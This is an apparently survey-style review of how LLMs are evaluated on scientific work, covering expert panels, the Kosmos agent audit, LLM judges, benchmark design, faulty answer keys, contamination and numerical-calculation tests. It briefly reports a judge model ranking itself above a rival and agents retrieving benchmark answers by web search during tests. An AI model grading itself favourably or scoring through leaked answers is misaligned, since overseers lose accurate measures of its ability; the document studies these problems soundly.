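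The systems also cited claims that later work had superseded. For some cuprates, they presented early evidence for one type of electron pairing and left out newer papers that had revised it, even though those papers were in the database. NotebookLM, which scored highest on evidence, attributed a finding about the symmetry of the pairing to neutron scattering, which does not probe that symmetry. None of the references it listed mentioned the technique. A student who saw only the evidence grade would have had no reason to doubt the statement.

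Other failures involved judgement about sources and figures. The web-based systems cited popular articles and repeated speculative theories without caveats. A physicist asked about the size of the magnetic vortices in these materials might measure one against the scale bar in a well-known published image. Neither of the systems that supplied images retrieved that one, and the team's own system generally chose figures by their captions.

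These findings are now out of date. The team collected the answers in early December 2024, and the experts graded them in early 2025. By November 2025, the date on the paper, several panel members had noticed that newer models handled text better. Several had also seen answers improve after follow-up questions, but the study graded only first replies.

In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (June 2026), Cheng, He and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read about 18,000 highly cited papers on superconductivity and score each one from 0 to 5 for its support of nine proposed mechanisms. Many of the patterns in the scores matched what specialists already believed, such as the link between magnetic explanations and neutron scattering. When the team repeated the scoring on 50 papers with different prompts, settings and models, the overall distribution of scores stayed much the same. Switching models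 made the most difference, and all the models tested came from OpenAI.

This suggests that the scores are stable but not necessarily accurate, because a model that consistently misreads a type of paper will also give stable scores. Cheng and colleagues did not have experts grade a fresh sample of the scores blind. They acknowledge that their method cannot fully separate findings from authors' interpretations, or tell whether one paper cites another to support it or to criticize it. A system must be able to do both to recognize a superseded claim. The study therefore shows that a 2026 model can sort a large literature plausibly, but it doesn't show whether current models still make the mistakes that the panel saw in 2024. Testing that would require experts to blindly grade current systems' answers to the same 67 questions.

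### The Kosmos audit

Experts can also grade the statements in a finished piece of research. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) did this for an agent of the same name, made by the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a goal, and it spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching the literature and writing reports. The team took 102 statements from three reports it considered representative and asked scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted. The scientists could not see the code or papers that Kosmos cited for the statements. They judged 81 of the 102 statements (79.4%) accurate.

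That figure is a share of individual statements, and the standard for accuracy depended on the type of statement. For data analysis, the scientists ran their own analysis and checked whether it supported the central idea. For claims about the literature, they looked for support in published papers. For interpretations, they assumed that the summary of results they received was correct and judged only whether the statement was a reasonable inference from it. The accuracy rates were 85.5% for data analysis (47 of 55 statements), 82.1% for claims about the literature (23 of 28) and 57.9% for interpretations (11 of 19).

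A report's scientific point usually lies in its interpretations, but these scored lowest, even though the scientists accepted the underlying results without checking them. Only 19 interpretations were graded, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. In one refuted interpretation, it treated a change in fat composition from 30.0% to 31.0% as evidence of a mechanism for protecting cells. In a refuted data analysis, it seemed to have mixed up values from different mice, which made a weak correlation look strong.

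The 79.4% accuracy figure for Kosmos applies to individual statements and is not the chance that a discovery is true. If a conclusion depended on five statements, each with an independent 79.4% chance of being right, all five would be right only about 32% of the time. Mitchener and colleagues also acknowledge that a report can be entirely accurate but uninteresting. When a scientist marked a statement as "unsure" because it was unclear, the team clarified it and asked for a definite verdict, so the published figure has no category for statements that remained doubtful.

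*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025), an outside check, tested three whole hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed in radiation biology by comparing each with what randomly chosen genes would achieve. One hypothesis linked a score based on five DNA-repair genes to cells' response to radiation. The correlation was weak and ran in the wrong direction, and 76% of random five-gene sets produced one at least as strong. Another hypothesis named two genes. One of them, CDO1, beat all but 0.4% of random genes, while the other was unremarkable. The third proposed a set of 12 genes to predict the return of prostate cancer, and the results were ambiguous. Nusrat and Nusrat count one success, one uncertain result and one failure, but three hypotheses are too few to estimate a success rate. Their method can catch a problem that the statement audit could miss, because a scientist might reproduce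 a correlation exactly without noticing that random genes do just as well.

Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues (2026) object in *Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems* that nobody can rerun an audit like the one of Kosmos, because it consists of readers' judgements of statements the agent has already written. A new version of the agent would write different statements and need new readers. Such an audit is therefore a poor way to track progress, but it showed how Kosmos goes wrong when it interprets its own results, which a benchmark with fixed tasks could not have done.

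### Replacing experts with LLM judges

Expert grading is slow and expensive, and the cuprate study's models were out of date before its results appeared. Large benchmarks would be impossible for experts to grade. The fusion benchmark from Los Alamos produced 16,500 answers and relied on three LLM judges, which are language models that grade another model's answers. An LLM judge can mark thousands of answers in hours, and researchers can run it again whenever a new model appears.

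In an early study from 2024, Dinh and colleagues compared lecturers' grades for seven models on university computer science exams with grades from GPT-4V. The correlation was 0.948 for whole exams but only about 0.7 for individual questions. The whole-exam figure is higher because errors in opposite directions cancel when the marks are added up. Correlation also doesn't show whether one grader is consistently stricter than the other. For example, GPT-4V gave GPT-3.5 an average of 38.0%, while the lecturers gave it 32.8%. Without reference answers, GPT-4V always ranked itself above Claude, although the lecturers had graded Claude slightly higher.

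Later studies of newer judges have found fairly good agreement with experts, with wide variation between tasks. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median kappa of 0.78 between judges and experts across ten studies. It also describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts 51% of the time. A claim that a judge "agrees with experts" therefore means little without details of which experts were used and how their verdicts were combined.

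An automated judge's agreement with experts is most usefully compared with the experts' agreement with each other. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), judges reached kappas of 0.77 to 0.84 against the combined verdict of five experts, within the range for pairs of experts. This comparison slightly favors the judges, because a combined verdict is less erratic than one person's. Against individual experts, the judges' kappas were still respectable, at 0.66 to 0.88. The judge did less well in *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams. Two human reviewers had a kappa of 0.82 with each other, but the judge's kappas with them were only 0.69 and 0.64.

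The judge's main error on the Brazilian exams was accepting points that the human graders rejected. The study treats leniency as a better error than strictness for a benchmark meant to rank models. That is reasonable only if the judge is equally lenient to every model, and it may be more lenient to models that write more plausible wrong answers. Even equal leniency would inflate estimates of how often a model is right.

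*RealMath-Eval* (2026) examines the same fault more closely in the grading of students' mathematics. Judges were too generous when a solution followed a plausible path or reached the right final answer. In two of the cases examined, the judge named the student's key error and still gave too many marks. A rubric that states the penalty for each missing step might fix that, but better error detection would not. But judges are not always lenient. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work in which LLM graders scored essays lower than humans did and penalized minor errors that humans overlooked.

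Adding more model judges has limited benefit because their errors overlap. The same paper cites 2025 research on more than 350 models, which found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies. Model judges can also agree where experts have good reason to differ. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models grading Thai law essays had an average weighted kappa of 0.71 with one another, compared with 0.47 for three human examiners. Most of the gap came from three of the 15 essays, on points that the regulations did not cover. The examiners' disagreement was a sign that those essays had no clear grade, and using only a panel of models would have hidden it.

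Lu (2026), in *Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model*, shows both the value of LLM judges and the danger of relying on their agreement. One model had extracted the database's records from published papers, and two others checked 500 of them against the full text. The first judge found 38 temperatures that the source papers had calculated, 15 of which the database had stored as measurements. Models are well suited to narrow, tedious checks like this. The two judges agreed 96% of the time on whether a record matched its source, but because they accepted nearly everything, their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.71. Both also came from the same company, DeepSeek, and could make the same mistakes. Lu read the records that the first judge had rejected, but any errors that both judges missed would be among the 453 records they both accepted. Lu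 writes that their agreement is "not a guarantee about the records".

An evaluator who uses a judge should therefore have experts grade a random sample of the same answers blind, including many that the judge accepted. The evaluator should report kappa, the difference in average score and the agreement between the experts. The evaluator has to repeat the comparison for each new subject and type of question, because a judge that does well on short factual answers may do badly on proofs.

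Any judge that only reads the finished answer will miss some errors. Avanesyan and colleagues give the example of a program that classifies brain scans from several hospitals and has learned to use signs of where each scan was made. Its code and reported accuracy can look sound, and the fault appears only when someone runs the program on scans from a hospital that was not in its training data.

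## Building and reading a benchmark of scientific knowledge

In a panel evaluation, experts grade answers after the models have written them, whereas the makers of a benchmark do most of the judging in advance. They decide what counts as a correct answer and how to score it, so anyone can then test a new model without consulting the experts again. Any mistake in these decisions affects every score the benchmark produces.

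### Making the test

Benchmark makers first define the ability they want to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues found that 78% of the benchmark articles they reviewed gave a definition, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems meant to test informal reasoning, has one of the clearer definitions. Even there, a model can answer wrongly because it misread the text, planned the steps badly or made an arithmetic mistake. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring these skills separately, because otherwise nobody can tell which of them caused a low score.

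The next step is to sample the field. A benchmark's questions stand in for all the questions its makers could have asked, so the makers should list the field's topics and types of task and draw questions from each. About 39% of the benchmarks in the review relied at least partly on data that was easy to get, and only 17% used any random sampling. Convenient questions can mislead in ways that are hard to see. For example, an exam taken without calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score on it does not predict how well a model will handle numbers that make the arithmetic harder.

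Then experts write the questions and check each other's work. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful example of this for a two-part OpenAI benchmark. For the Olympiad part, 42 former medallists and national coaches wrote short-answer problems at the level of the international science olympiads. For the Research part, 45 scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, wrote open-ended tasks like those that come up within a research project, each meant to take at least three to five hours. At least one other expert reviewed each Olympiad problem, and at least two reviewed each Research problem. If the writer and a reviewer disagreed and could not resolve it, the team dropped the question.

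The writers also tried their drafts on OpenAI's internal models, and rewrote or discarded those that the models answered well. This kept the test hard but made it harder for those models than for others, so Wang, Lin and colleagues expect the scores to be biased against OpenAI's models.

The makers also have to choose the form of the answers. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark and leave no room for dispute, but a model can guess or work backwards from the options. Free answers are closer to real work but harder to mark. The Olympiad part of FrontierScience compromises by asking for a single number, formula or short phrase. One problem involves two large bodies that orbit each other at a distance R, and asks where a small third body can stay at rest relative to them on the far side of the heavier one. The answer is −R(1 + 5α/12), where α is the lighter body's small share of the combined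 mass. A grader only has to check whether the model's formula is equivalent.

The Research part uses a fuller scoring rule, with a ten-point rubric for each task. One task is about waves that cross the magnetic field in a plasma whose electrons are hotter in one direction than in another. An answer earns one point for finding the general relation between a wave's frequency and its wavelength, another for simplifying it correctly for a cold plasma, and 1.5 for the condition under which the waves become unstable. An answer counts as a success if it earns at least seven points. Because the final score counts only successes, a model that earned six points on every task would score 0%, while a model that earned ten points on a quarter of the tasks and none on the rest would score 25%. GPT-5 marks the answers, and Wang, Lin and colleagues report that its marks did not differ meaningfully from human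 ones. But GPT-5 also tied for first place on the Research part, so it would help to see expert grades for each model separately.

Makers who want a benchmark to last keep some questions secret. OpenAI's team wrote more than 500 Olympiad and 200 Research questions, published 100 and 60 of them, and kept the rest to check for contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions or their answers. A model that has memorized the public questions should do better on them than on the secret ones. But experts chose which questions to publish, so the two sets may also differ in difficulty. The warning sign is therefore a gap much larger than other models show.

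Finally, the makers measure how people and naive methods score on the same questions. FrontierScience has no human baseline, and its tasks are so specialized that a fair one might need a separate group of experts for each specialty. Without a human baseline, readers can't tell whether 25% on the Research part is a poor result or better than most scientists would manage outside their own field.

### From 39% to 92% on GPQA

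GPQA, released in November 2023, is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions written by experts with doctorates. The answers are hard to find by searching the web. At the time, GPT-4 scored 39%, and the expert baseline was 70%. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, which means GPT-4 had covered less than a third of the distance from guessing to the expert baseline. Two years later, GPT-5.2 scored 92%.

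For most of that time GPQA recorded a large gain in ability on a fixed set of questions, as a benchmark should. It is now saturated, meaning that good models score too near the top for it to distinguish between them. GPQA Diamond, the hardest and most widely used part, has 198 questions, so a model that scores 92% gets about 16 wrong. Some of those may be errors in the answer key. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, dropped GPQA Diamond from its overall index for this reason.

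A score above the expert baseline means only that a model beat those particular experts on those particular questions. The baseline itself is also less certain than it looks. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* page gives 65% for experts on the Diamond questions, not 70%, and 34% for skilled non-experts who could use the web.

Harder benchmarks have taken over GPQA's role. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. CritPt has about 70 unpublished research problems in physics. The Humanity's Last Exam scores below come from AI Stats, a website that tracks results announced by AI companies.

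| Benchmark | Highest score | Room to separate strong models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 92% (GPT-5.2, December 2025) | Almost none |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64.7% (Claude Mythos Preview with tools, April 2026) | Some |
| FrontierScience, Olympiad part | 77% (GPT-5.2) | Some |
| FrontierScience, Research part | 25% (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5) | A lot |
| CritPt | 35.7% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | A lot |

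The leading models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam were still spread out in the first half of 2026. In April, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 57.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54.7%. Claude Mythos 5 scored 64.5% in June. But each company ran the exam itself, with its own tools, so part of the spread may come from differences in set-up.

On the Olympiad part of FrontierScience, GPT-5.2 was only one point ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. The Research part left much more room for improvement, but the published results stop at GPT-5.2, and models have improved a great deal since.

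The three highest scores on CritPt all belong to Claude Fable 5.2 at different levels of thinking time, and no other model scored above 32.9%. One problem is worth about 1.4 points, so the difference between 35.7% and 35.4% at the two highest thinking levels is meaningless. A second version of CritPt has revised problems and a tool for running code, so its scores can't be compared with those from the first version.

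### Wrong answers in the key

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) was designed to contain questions that the models of the time could not answer, and its selection process let in errors. The instructions estimated that reviewers would spend three to five minutes on each question. Reviewers did not have to check an answer if solving the question would take more than five minutes, and they had to discard any exact-answer question that a model got right.

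Discarding the questions that models answer correctly raises the share of faulty questions in a benchmark. Suppose 5 of every 100 draft questions have a wrong answer in the key, and models can solve 80% of the other 95. Only 19 of the 95 sound questions remain, but so do nearly all of the 5 faulty ones, because a correct answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

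Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, audited all 2,500 questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models and a final decision by experts at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. More of the exam is sound than the roughly one quarter that passed unchanged, because some revisions changed only the written explanation, which has no effect on scores. Many of the uncertain questions were ones that the auditors lacked the expertise to settle.

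The models' scores give a better idea of how badly the errors affected the benchmark. With the corrected questions and answers, GPT-5.2's score rose from 33.4% to 43.3% on all the text-only questions, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on those whose wording or answer had changed. Dividing the first gain by the second suggests that the changed questions made up about 26% of the test, and most of the other models' scores give the same share.

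*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions, 16 of which had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, the answer to a question about metal fatigue depended on how many loading cycles counted as the maximum. The answer key used ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a model that chose it was marked wrong despite sound reasoning.

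An audit also involves judgement. One computing question described a technique in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each word, and asked how often the second accepts if the two models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than always, because of small numerical differences in the hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is correct in theory, although an engineer could defend the original. They also found suspect questions partly by checking where models disagreed with the answer key. This method finds correct answers that were marked wrong more easily than wrong answers that were marked correct, so the rise in scores may be somewhat too large.

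The errors lowered the scores of all seven models in the main results but did not change their ranking. Each model gained between 8 and 12 points on the revised exam, and Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek V3.2 shrank from 15.5 points to 11.8. A reader could still have used the original exam to choose the best model, but would have underestimated how often it was right.

### What a subject average hides

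*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (December 2025) introduces the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, which has 1,125 questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The paper divides real research projects into 43 kinds of task, called scenarios. Each question belongs to one scenario, so a score gives some indication of how well a model does a job that a scientist might give it.

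GPT-5 averaged 0.60 out of 1 in chemistry, but its scores varied so much between tasks that the average is a poor guide to how useful the model is for any one of them. It scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from a target molecule to simpler ingredients. It scored only 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a technique that reveals how atoms are arranged from the way their nuclei respond to radio waves in a magnetic field. Those scores correspond to about 41 of 48 questions and 7 of 31, a difference much too large to be explained by chance.

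An average also depends on how many questions of each type the makers happened to include. Pooling these 48 retrosynthesis and 31 NMR questions gives GPT-5 an average of 0.61. If the counts were reversed, the model would average 0.47 with the same accuracy on each type. Counting the two scenarios equally gives 0.54. All three averages are correct, but a chemist who has to identify an unknown compound needs the NMR score of 0.23.

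Models can succeed at a whole project despite low scores on questions about its parts, and the reverse also happens. The leading models did well on questions about single steps of retrosynthesis, but when they had to produce complete multistep routes, they often proposed invalid molecules or reactions and did no better than traditional software. GPT-4o did best among them on complete routes, though it was older than the others and did not reason at length before answering.

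These models are no longer the strongest, and GPT-5's score of 0.23 is a poor guide to how well a model from late 2026 reads NMR data. The advice to look up the score for the task at hand still applies. GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA Diamond, and the chemist could not have judged from that score how well it reads NMR data.

### Measuring from a naive score to an expert one

A score is easier to interpret next to an anchor, a reference score measured on the same task. STEMBench, by Avanesyan and colleagues (November 2026), uses two anchors. The benchmark consists of twelve research problems in particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience. A model working as an agent gets the data, a set of tools and one hour, without internet access. A program then scores its work on hidden data, using the measure researchers in that field already use to compare methods. The naive anchor is the score of a submission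 that uses no knowledge of the field. The expert anchor is the score of a published method that the team reproduced and ran.

In one problem, the agent must estimate the signal strength of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists make by colliding protons. Signal strength is how often the particle appears compared with what theory predicts. The agent receives ten million simulated collisions and must then give a range for the signal strength in each of a series of simulated experiments. In these experiments, six other quantities have been shifted by hidden amounts, much as imperfections in a real detector would shift them. Narrow ranges score better, but only if they contain the true value often enough.

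Giving the same range every time scores 0.400, and the published method scores 0.687. The best model on this problem, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.48 over three runs. Someone who saw only that number might think that it had done about half of the task. Measured between the anchors, it had come much less far:

(0.48 − 0.400) / (0.687 − 0.400) ≈ 0.28

Opus 5 covered about 28% of the distance from the naive method to the expert method. GLM 5.2 averaged 0.28 on the raw scale, which is worse than giving the same range every time.

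On Dark Machines, a problem about searching for unusual collisions, GLM 5.2 had the highest average score, 0.32. This is a much better result than Opus 5's 0.48 on the Higgs problem, even though the score is lower, because the expert anchor for Dark Machines is only 0.221. Avanesyan and colleagues report raw scores beside both anchors instead of a single fraction like the one above, because the fraction loses information when the anchors are close together.

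On seven of the twelve problems, at least one of the eight models beat the expert anchor. Picking the best of eight after seeing the results overstates the models' performance only a little here, since Gemini 3.1 Pro alone beat the anchor on six. These are strong results for an hour's work. The team chose only problems that already had some solution, which a model may have read about in training, so the results show that a model can match or improve on a known method. All the models fell short of the anchor on the other five problems, which were the Higgs problem and four in neuroscience, including one that asks for autism diagnoses from brain scans made at sites not in the training data.

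Some of STEMBench's averages also mislead. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest average in particle physics without coming first on any of the four problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro led in neuroscience with an average of 0.32, which includes a perfect 1.00 on one problem and 0.00 on another. The averages also mix ability with reliability. GLM 5.2 reached 0.94 in its best run at finding signs of new particles, above the expert anchor of 0.912, but averaged 0.62. Each model had only three runs per problem, so such averages could change a good deal if someone repeated the test.

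### Questions the model has already seen

A model whose training data included a benchmark's questions and answers can score well from memory. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) checked 513 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and counted a question as contaminated if a web search returned a good part of its wording together with the exact answer. By this measure, 13.8% of all the questions were contaminated, as were 18.1% of those in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Finding a question on the web doesn't prove that a given model trained on it or remembers it. The check would also have missed questions that appear online only in reworded form.

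Agents with web access can get answers more directly, by finding them during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three degrees of this problem. In the mildest, the agent's search brings up a site associated with the benchmark. In a more serious case, the agent opens a page that contains the question or its source passage, but not the answer. In the worst case, the page contains both the question and its answer. The team mainly tested an agent called Tongyi DeepResearch. On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, it opened a page with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions, and got almost all of those right.

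Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam that such leaks can raise scores by up to 4%. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on the 77 where its searches had brought up no suspect site. Treating that gap as the effect of leaks assumes that the two groups of questions were equally hard. That assumption can fail, since on MedQA, a medical benchmark, the agent did worse on the questions with suspect sites. The team detected a page with the answer for only three of the 149 questions, so copying those answers could have added at most two points. The evidence of a large effect is therefore weak for the newer benchmark, though the problem is serious for older exam questions copied all over the web.

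One defence is to put a unique string of characters in a benchmark's files, so that AI companies can find the files and leave them out of training. Another is to change the numbers in a question each time it is used. Evaluators can also run agents without internet access, as Avanesyan and colleagues did, or record every page an agent opens. The makers of CritPt keep the solutions secret and mark answers on their own server. Artificial Analysis now gives private test material, including CritPt's solutions, 40% of the weight in its index, twice as much as before.

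Keeping a benchmark's answers secret prevents outsiders from correcting them. The audits of Humanity's Last Exam were possible only because its answers were public. A good compromise is to publish a sample large enough for others to check and have independent experts audit the rest in private.

### Repeating, comparing and tracking

Other researchers can find and correct errors in a benchmark. After Zhai and colleagues corrected the answer key to Humanity's Last Exam, they could rescore every model and see how much the errors had affected the results. An expert who misjudged a model in a long conversation can't rerun that conversation with a dozen other models. The STEMBench team released its grading programs and both anchor submissions, so another team can confirm that it gets the same anchor scores and then test a new model.

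Because a test is easy to repeat, evaluators can also change one thing at a time. Wang, Lin and colleagues ran the Olympiad questions 20 times and the Research questions 30 times for each model. Raising GPT-5.2's thinking time from its lowest to its highest level increased its score from 67.5% to 77.1% on the Olympiad part and from 18% to 25% on the Research part. An older model, o3, did slightly worse on the Research part with high thinking time than with medium. A specialist who tried both settings on one or two problems would have been very unlikely to notice either effect.

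Giving many models the same questions can also show where their errors overlap, which is the problem that limits panels of LLM judges. On the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, the best models from four companies tended to do well and badly in the same scenarios, with correlations above 0.8 in chemistry and physics. On 4 of the 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous materials, all four models made the same mistake, so their agreement would have misled a chemist who trusted the majority answer.

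Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reported uncertainty or used a statistical test. They recommend studying the questions that models get wrong. If most of a model's errors on a chemistry test came from writing the answer in the wrong format, the score would measure formatting more than chemistry, and the makers could fix the test.

One benchmark is still a narrow basis for a claim about an ability. Kearns suggests estimating abilities from many benchmarks together, and shows why looking for a common factor in the scores isn't enough. Bigger models do better at almost everything, so that factor mostly measures size. Kearns instead proposes a statistical model in which size affects a model's abilities, the abilities affect its scores, and every score also contains some error. This statistical model predicted results on benchmarks left out of the analysis better than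 an earlier method that ignored such errors. The approach requires the size of each model, which the leading companies seldom disclose, so for now it is more useful for open models than for frontier ones.

Combining tests also lets researchers track progress after any one test is saturated. The research organization Epoch AI merges results from many benchmarks into a single index. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on it, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) scores 155.6, and Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) scores 156.3. The uncertainty ranges for the two Claude models overlap almost completely, so the index is weak evidence that the newer one is better. Someone choosing between them for chemistry would learn more from their scores on the relevant chemistry tasks.

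## Testing numerical calculation

A program can easily mark a numerical answer by comparing it with the answer key, but a wrong number doesn't show what went wrong. The model may have picked the wrong formula, made a false assumption about the physical situation, mixed up its units or made an arithmetic mistake. The cause matters for fixing the problem, because a calculator corrects bad arithmetic but not a wrong formula.

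### Telling the errors apart

Take two moles of an ideal gas at 25 °C in a 10-litre container. The pressure is

P = nRT/V = 2 × 8.314 × 298.15 / 0.010 ≈ 496,000 Pa, or 496 kPa

where n is the number of moles, R the gas constant, T the temperature in kelvin and V the volume in cubic metres. A model that multiplies by the volume has the wrong formula. One that applies the same law to two moles of a real gas squeezed into a tenth of a litre has made a false physical assumption, because the molecules are then too crowded for the law to hold. An answer of 496 Pa has the wrong unit, and an answer of 469 kPa probably comes from an arithmetic slip.

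The most direct way to separate these errors is to ask for the working and mark each part. *TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) did this for 420 problems about airflow and heating on hypersonic vehicles. An LLM judge scored each solution on eight criteria. Choosing the right formula counted for 20% of the total, while reading the given values correctly, keeping units consistent and getting the arithmetic right counted for 15% each.

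Test makers can also work out in advance which number each common mistake would produce. An answer of 41.6 kPa to the gas problem almost certainly comes from putting 25 into the formula instead of 298. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) calculated the answers that textbook shortcuts would give to problems in structural mechanics. Most wrong answers from the middle-ranking models matched one of these, while those from the two weakest models mostly matched none.

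Evaluators can test assumptions by changing a problem so that the usual method stops working. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 67 such problems, made by altering one condition in problems from atmospheric science. Among altered problems whose originals the model could solve, the weakest model failed 36% and the strongest failed 3%. The 3% probably understates the strongest model's failure rate, because GPT-5.5 proposed most of the altered problems and the team kept only those that a frontier model could solve.

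### Tolerances, units and partial credit

Suppose the answer key for the gas problem is "496 kPa". The table compares three ways of marking. The rubric is for answers that include working, and gives one point each for the formula, the inputs, the arithmetic and the final unit.

| Answer | Exact match | Within 1%, after converting units | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.96 bar | Wrong | Right | 4 out of 4 |
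| 496 Pa | Wrong | Wrong | 3 out of 4 |
| 41.6 kPa (Celsius used for kelvin) | Wrong | Wrong | 3 out of 4 |

Exact match rejects 4.96 bar, a correct answer, because of its unit. Comparing only the digits would be worse, because it would still reject that answer and would also accept 496 Pa, which is wrong. A tolerance with unit conversion grades all three answers correctly but doesn't distinguish between the two wrong ones. The rubric also gives those two the same total, so the evaluator has to report its four points separately to show that one model gave the wrong unit for a correct result and the other used the wrong temperature.

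The tolerance should be larger than rounding differences but smaller than the error from the nearest plausible mistake. Someone who uses 8.31 for the gas constant and 298 for the temperature gets 495 kPa, about 0.2% below the answer key, and deserves full marks. Someone who uses 0 °C by mistake gets 454 kPa, which is 8% too low but would pass a 10% tolerance. A limit of 1% or 5% accepts the first answer and rejects the second.

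The choice of tolerance can change a score greatly. On the hypersonic problems, GPT-5.2 came within 1% of the key on 51.9% of the questions and within 10% on another 29.0%, so its score could be 52% or 81% depending on the tolerance. Zheng and colleagues avoid a single cut-off by giving 0.7 of a mark for answers in the 10% band and 0.3 for answers up to 50% out. Widening an already moderate tolerance may matter less. When Ran and colleagues relaxed theirs from 5% to 20% on another set of problems, six models gained only 1.9 to 3.4 points, so most of the wrong answers were more than 20% out.

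Multiple-choice options can give a model credit for a wrong value, as a very wide tolerance would. That same set had 670 multiple-choice problems, and Ran's team also hid the options and asked models to write code that calculated the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 94.5% to 60.0%. Faulty answer keys explain part of the gap, but on the 480 problems whose keys passed an audit, the model still scored 96.5% with options and 78.3% without. In some responses, the model calculated a wrong value, found that it wasn't on the list and picked the nearest option.

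### How errors build up

If a model gets each step of a calculation right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every step of a ten-step problem right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599). At 99% per step, the chance of making no errors is 90% after ten steps and 60% after about 50. A high score on one-step questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can complete a long derivation correctly.

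Real errors are not fully independent, because a wrong formula at the start makes the later results wrong, and a model may notice and repair a slip. The simple calculation still fits some of the evidence. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) uses 150 small programs to generate engineering problems along with every intermediate value in the solution, and its current version tests eleven models available in 2026. Each extra intermediate value raised the odds of a wrong final answer by about a fifth, roughly the increase that independent slips would cause when a problem grows from five steps to six. The trend was clear for only three of the models individually, and longer problems may also be harder in other ways.

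Marking only the final answer doesn't show how much of the calculation a model got right. Wrong answers from the four lowest-scoring models still contained 46% to 59% of the correct intermediate values. An evaluator can credit sound work after an early mistake by recalculating each later step from the model's own earlier figures, as examiners often do with students.

### SciDA and remembered answers

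Changing the numbers in a problem helps to protect a benchmark from contamination, and it can also show how far models rely on remembered answers. *SciDA* (Zhou, Miao and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 olympiad-level problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, with the numbers replaced by variables and code to calculate the answer for any values. Each model tried every problem with its original numbers and with five sets of random numbers.

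All 14 models and set-ups tested scored about 12 to 20 percentage points lower on the new numbers. OpenAI's o3, which could run code, fell from 52.2% to 36.9%, and the weakest version of GPT-4o fell from 25.8% to 10.4%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that contamination is widespread.

Harder arithmetic may explain part of the drop. Problem writers often choose numbers that work out neatly, and random numbers rarely do. When the team read a sample of wrong answers from o3 and GPT-4o, calculation errors made up at least two-thirds of the errors in every subject except biology. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.1 points on the new numbers without code but only 11.6 with it, which also suggests that arithmetic played a part. The biology results are better evidence of memorization. o3 fell from 82% to 50% in biology, its largest drop in any subject, even though it could run code and calculation errors made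 up a smaller share of the errors there.

Ran and colleagues got a different result in 2026. They redrew the numbers in 346 textbook problems, five times each, and required the models to answer by writing code. None of the 16 model configurations did significantly worse, although the test could have missed an effect of less than about two points. Newer models can't fully explain the difference, because Qwen-2.5-72B, from 2024, didn't do significantly worse either. The choice of problems may matter more. Ran's team left out 90 problems because new numbers might have made them ill-posed, and textbook exercises may depend less on neat numbers than olympiad problems do.

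They also looked for memorization directly, by checking whether a wrong answer to a redrawn problem matched the answer to the original. On 12 problems, at least two models gave the old answer. These matches are much stronger evidence of memorization than a lower score, because bad arithmetic would hardly ever produce the old answer by chance.

### ORCA and everyday calculations

Most people who ask a chatbot for a number want something more ordinary, such as the value of their savings. For *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 such questions in areas including finance, health, physics and statistics. Most of the team work at Omni Calculator, which publishes online calculators, and they used its calculators as the answer key. In October 2025 they put the questions to five models through the developers' web interfaces. They don't say whether the models could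 run code there, so we can't tell from the scores how well the models calculate without tools.

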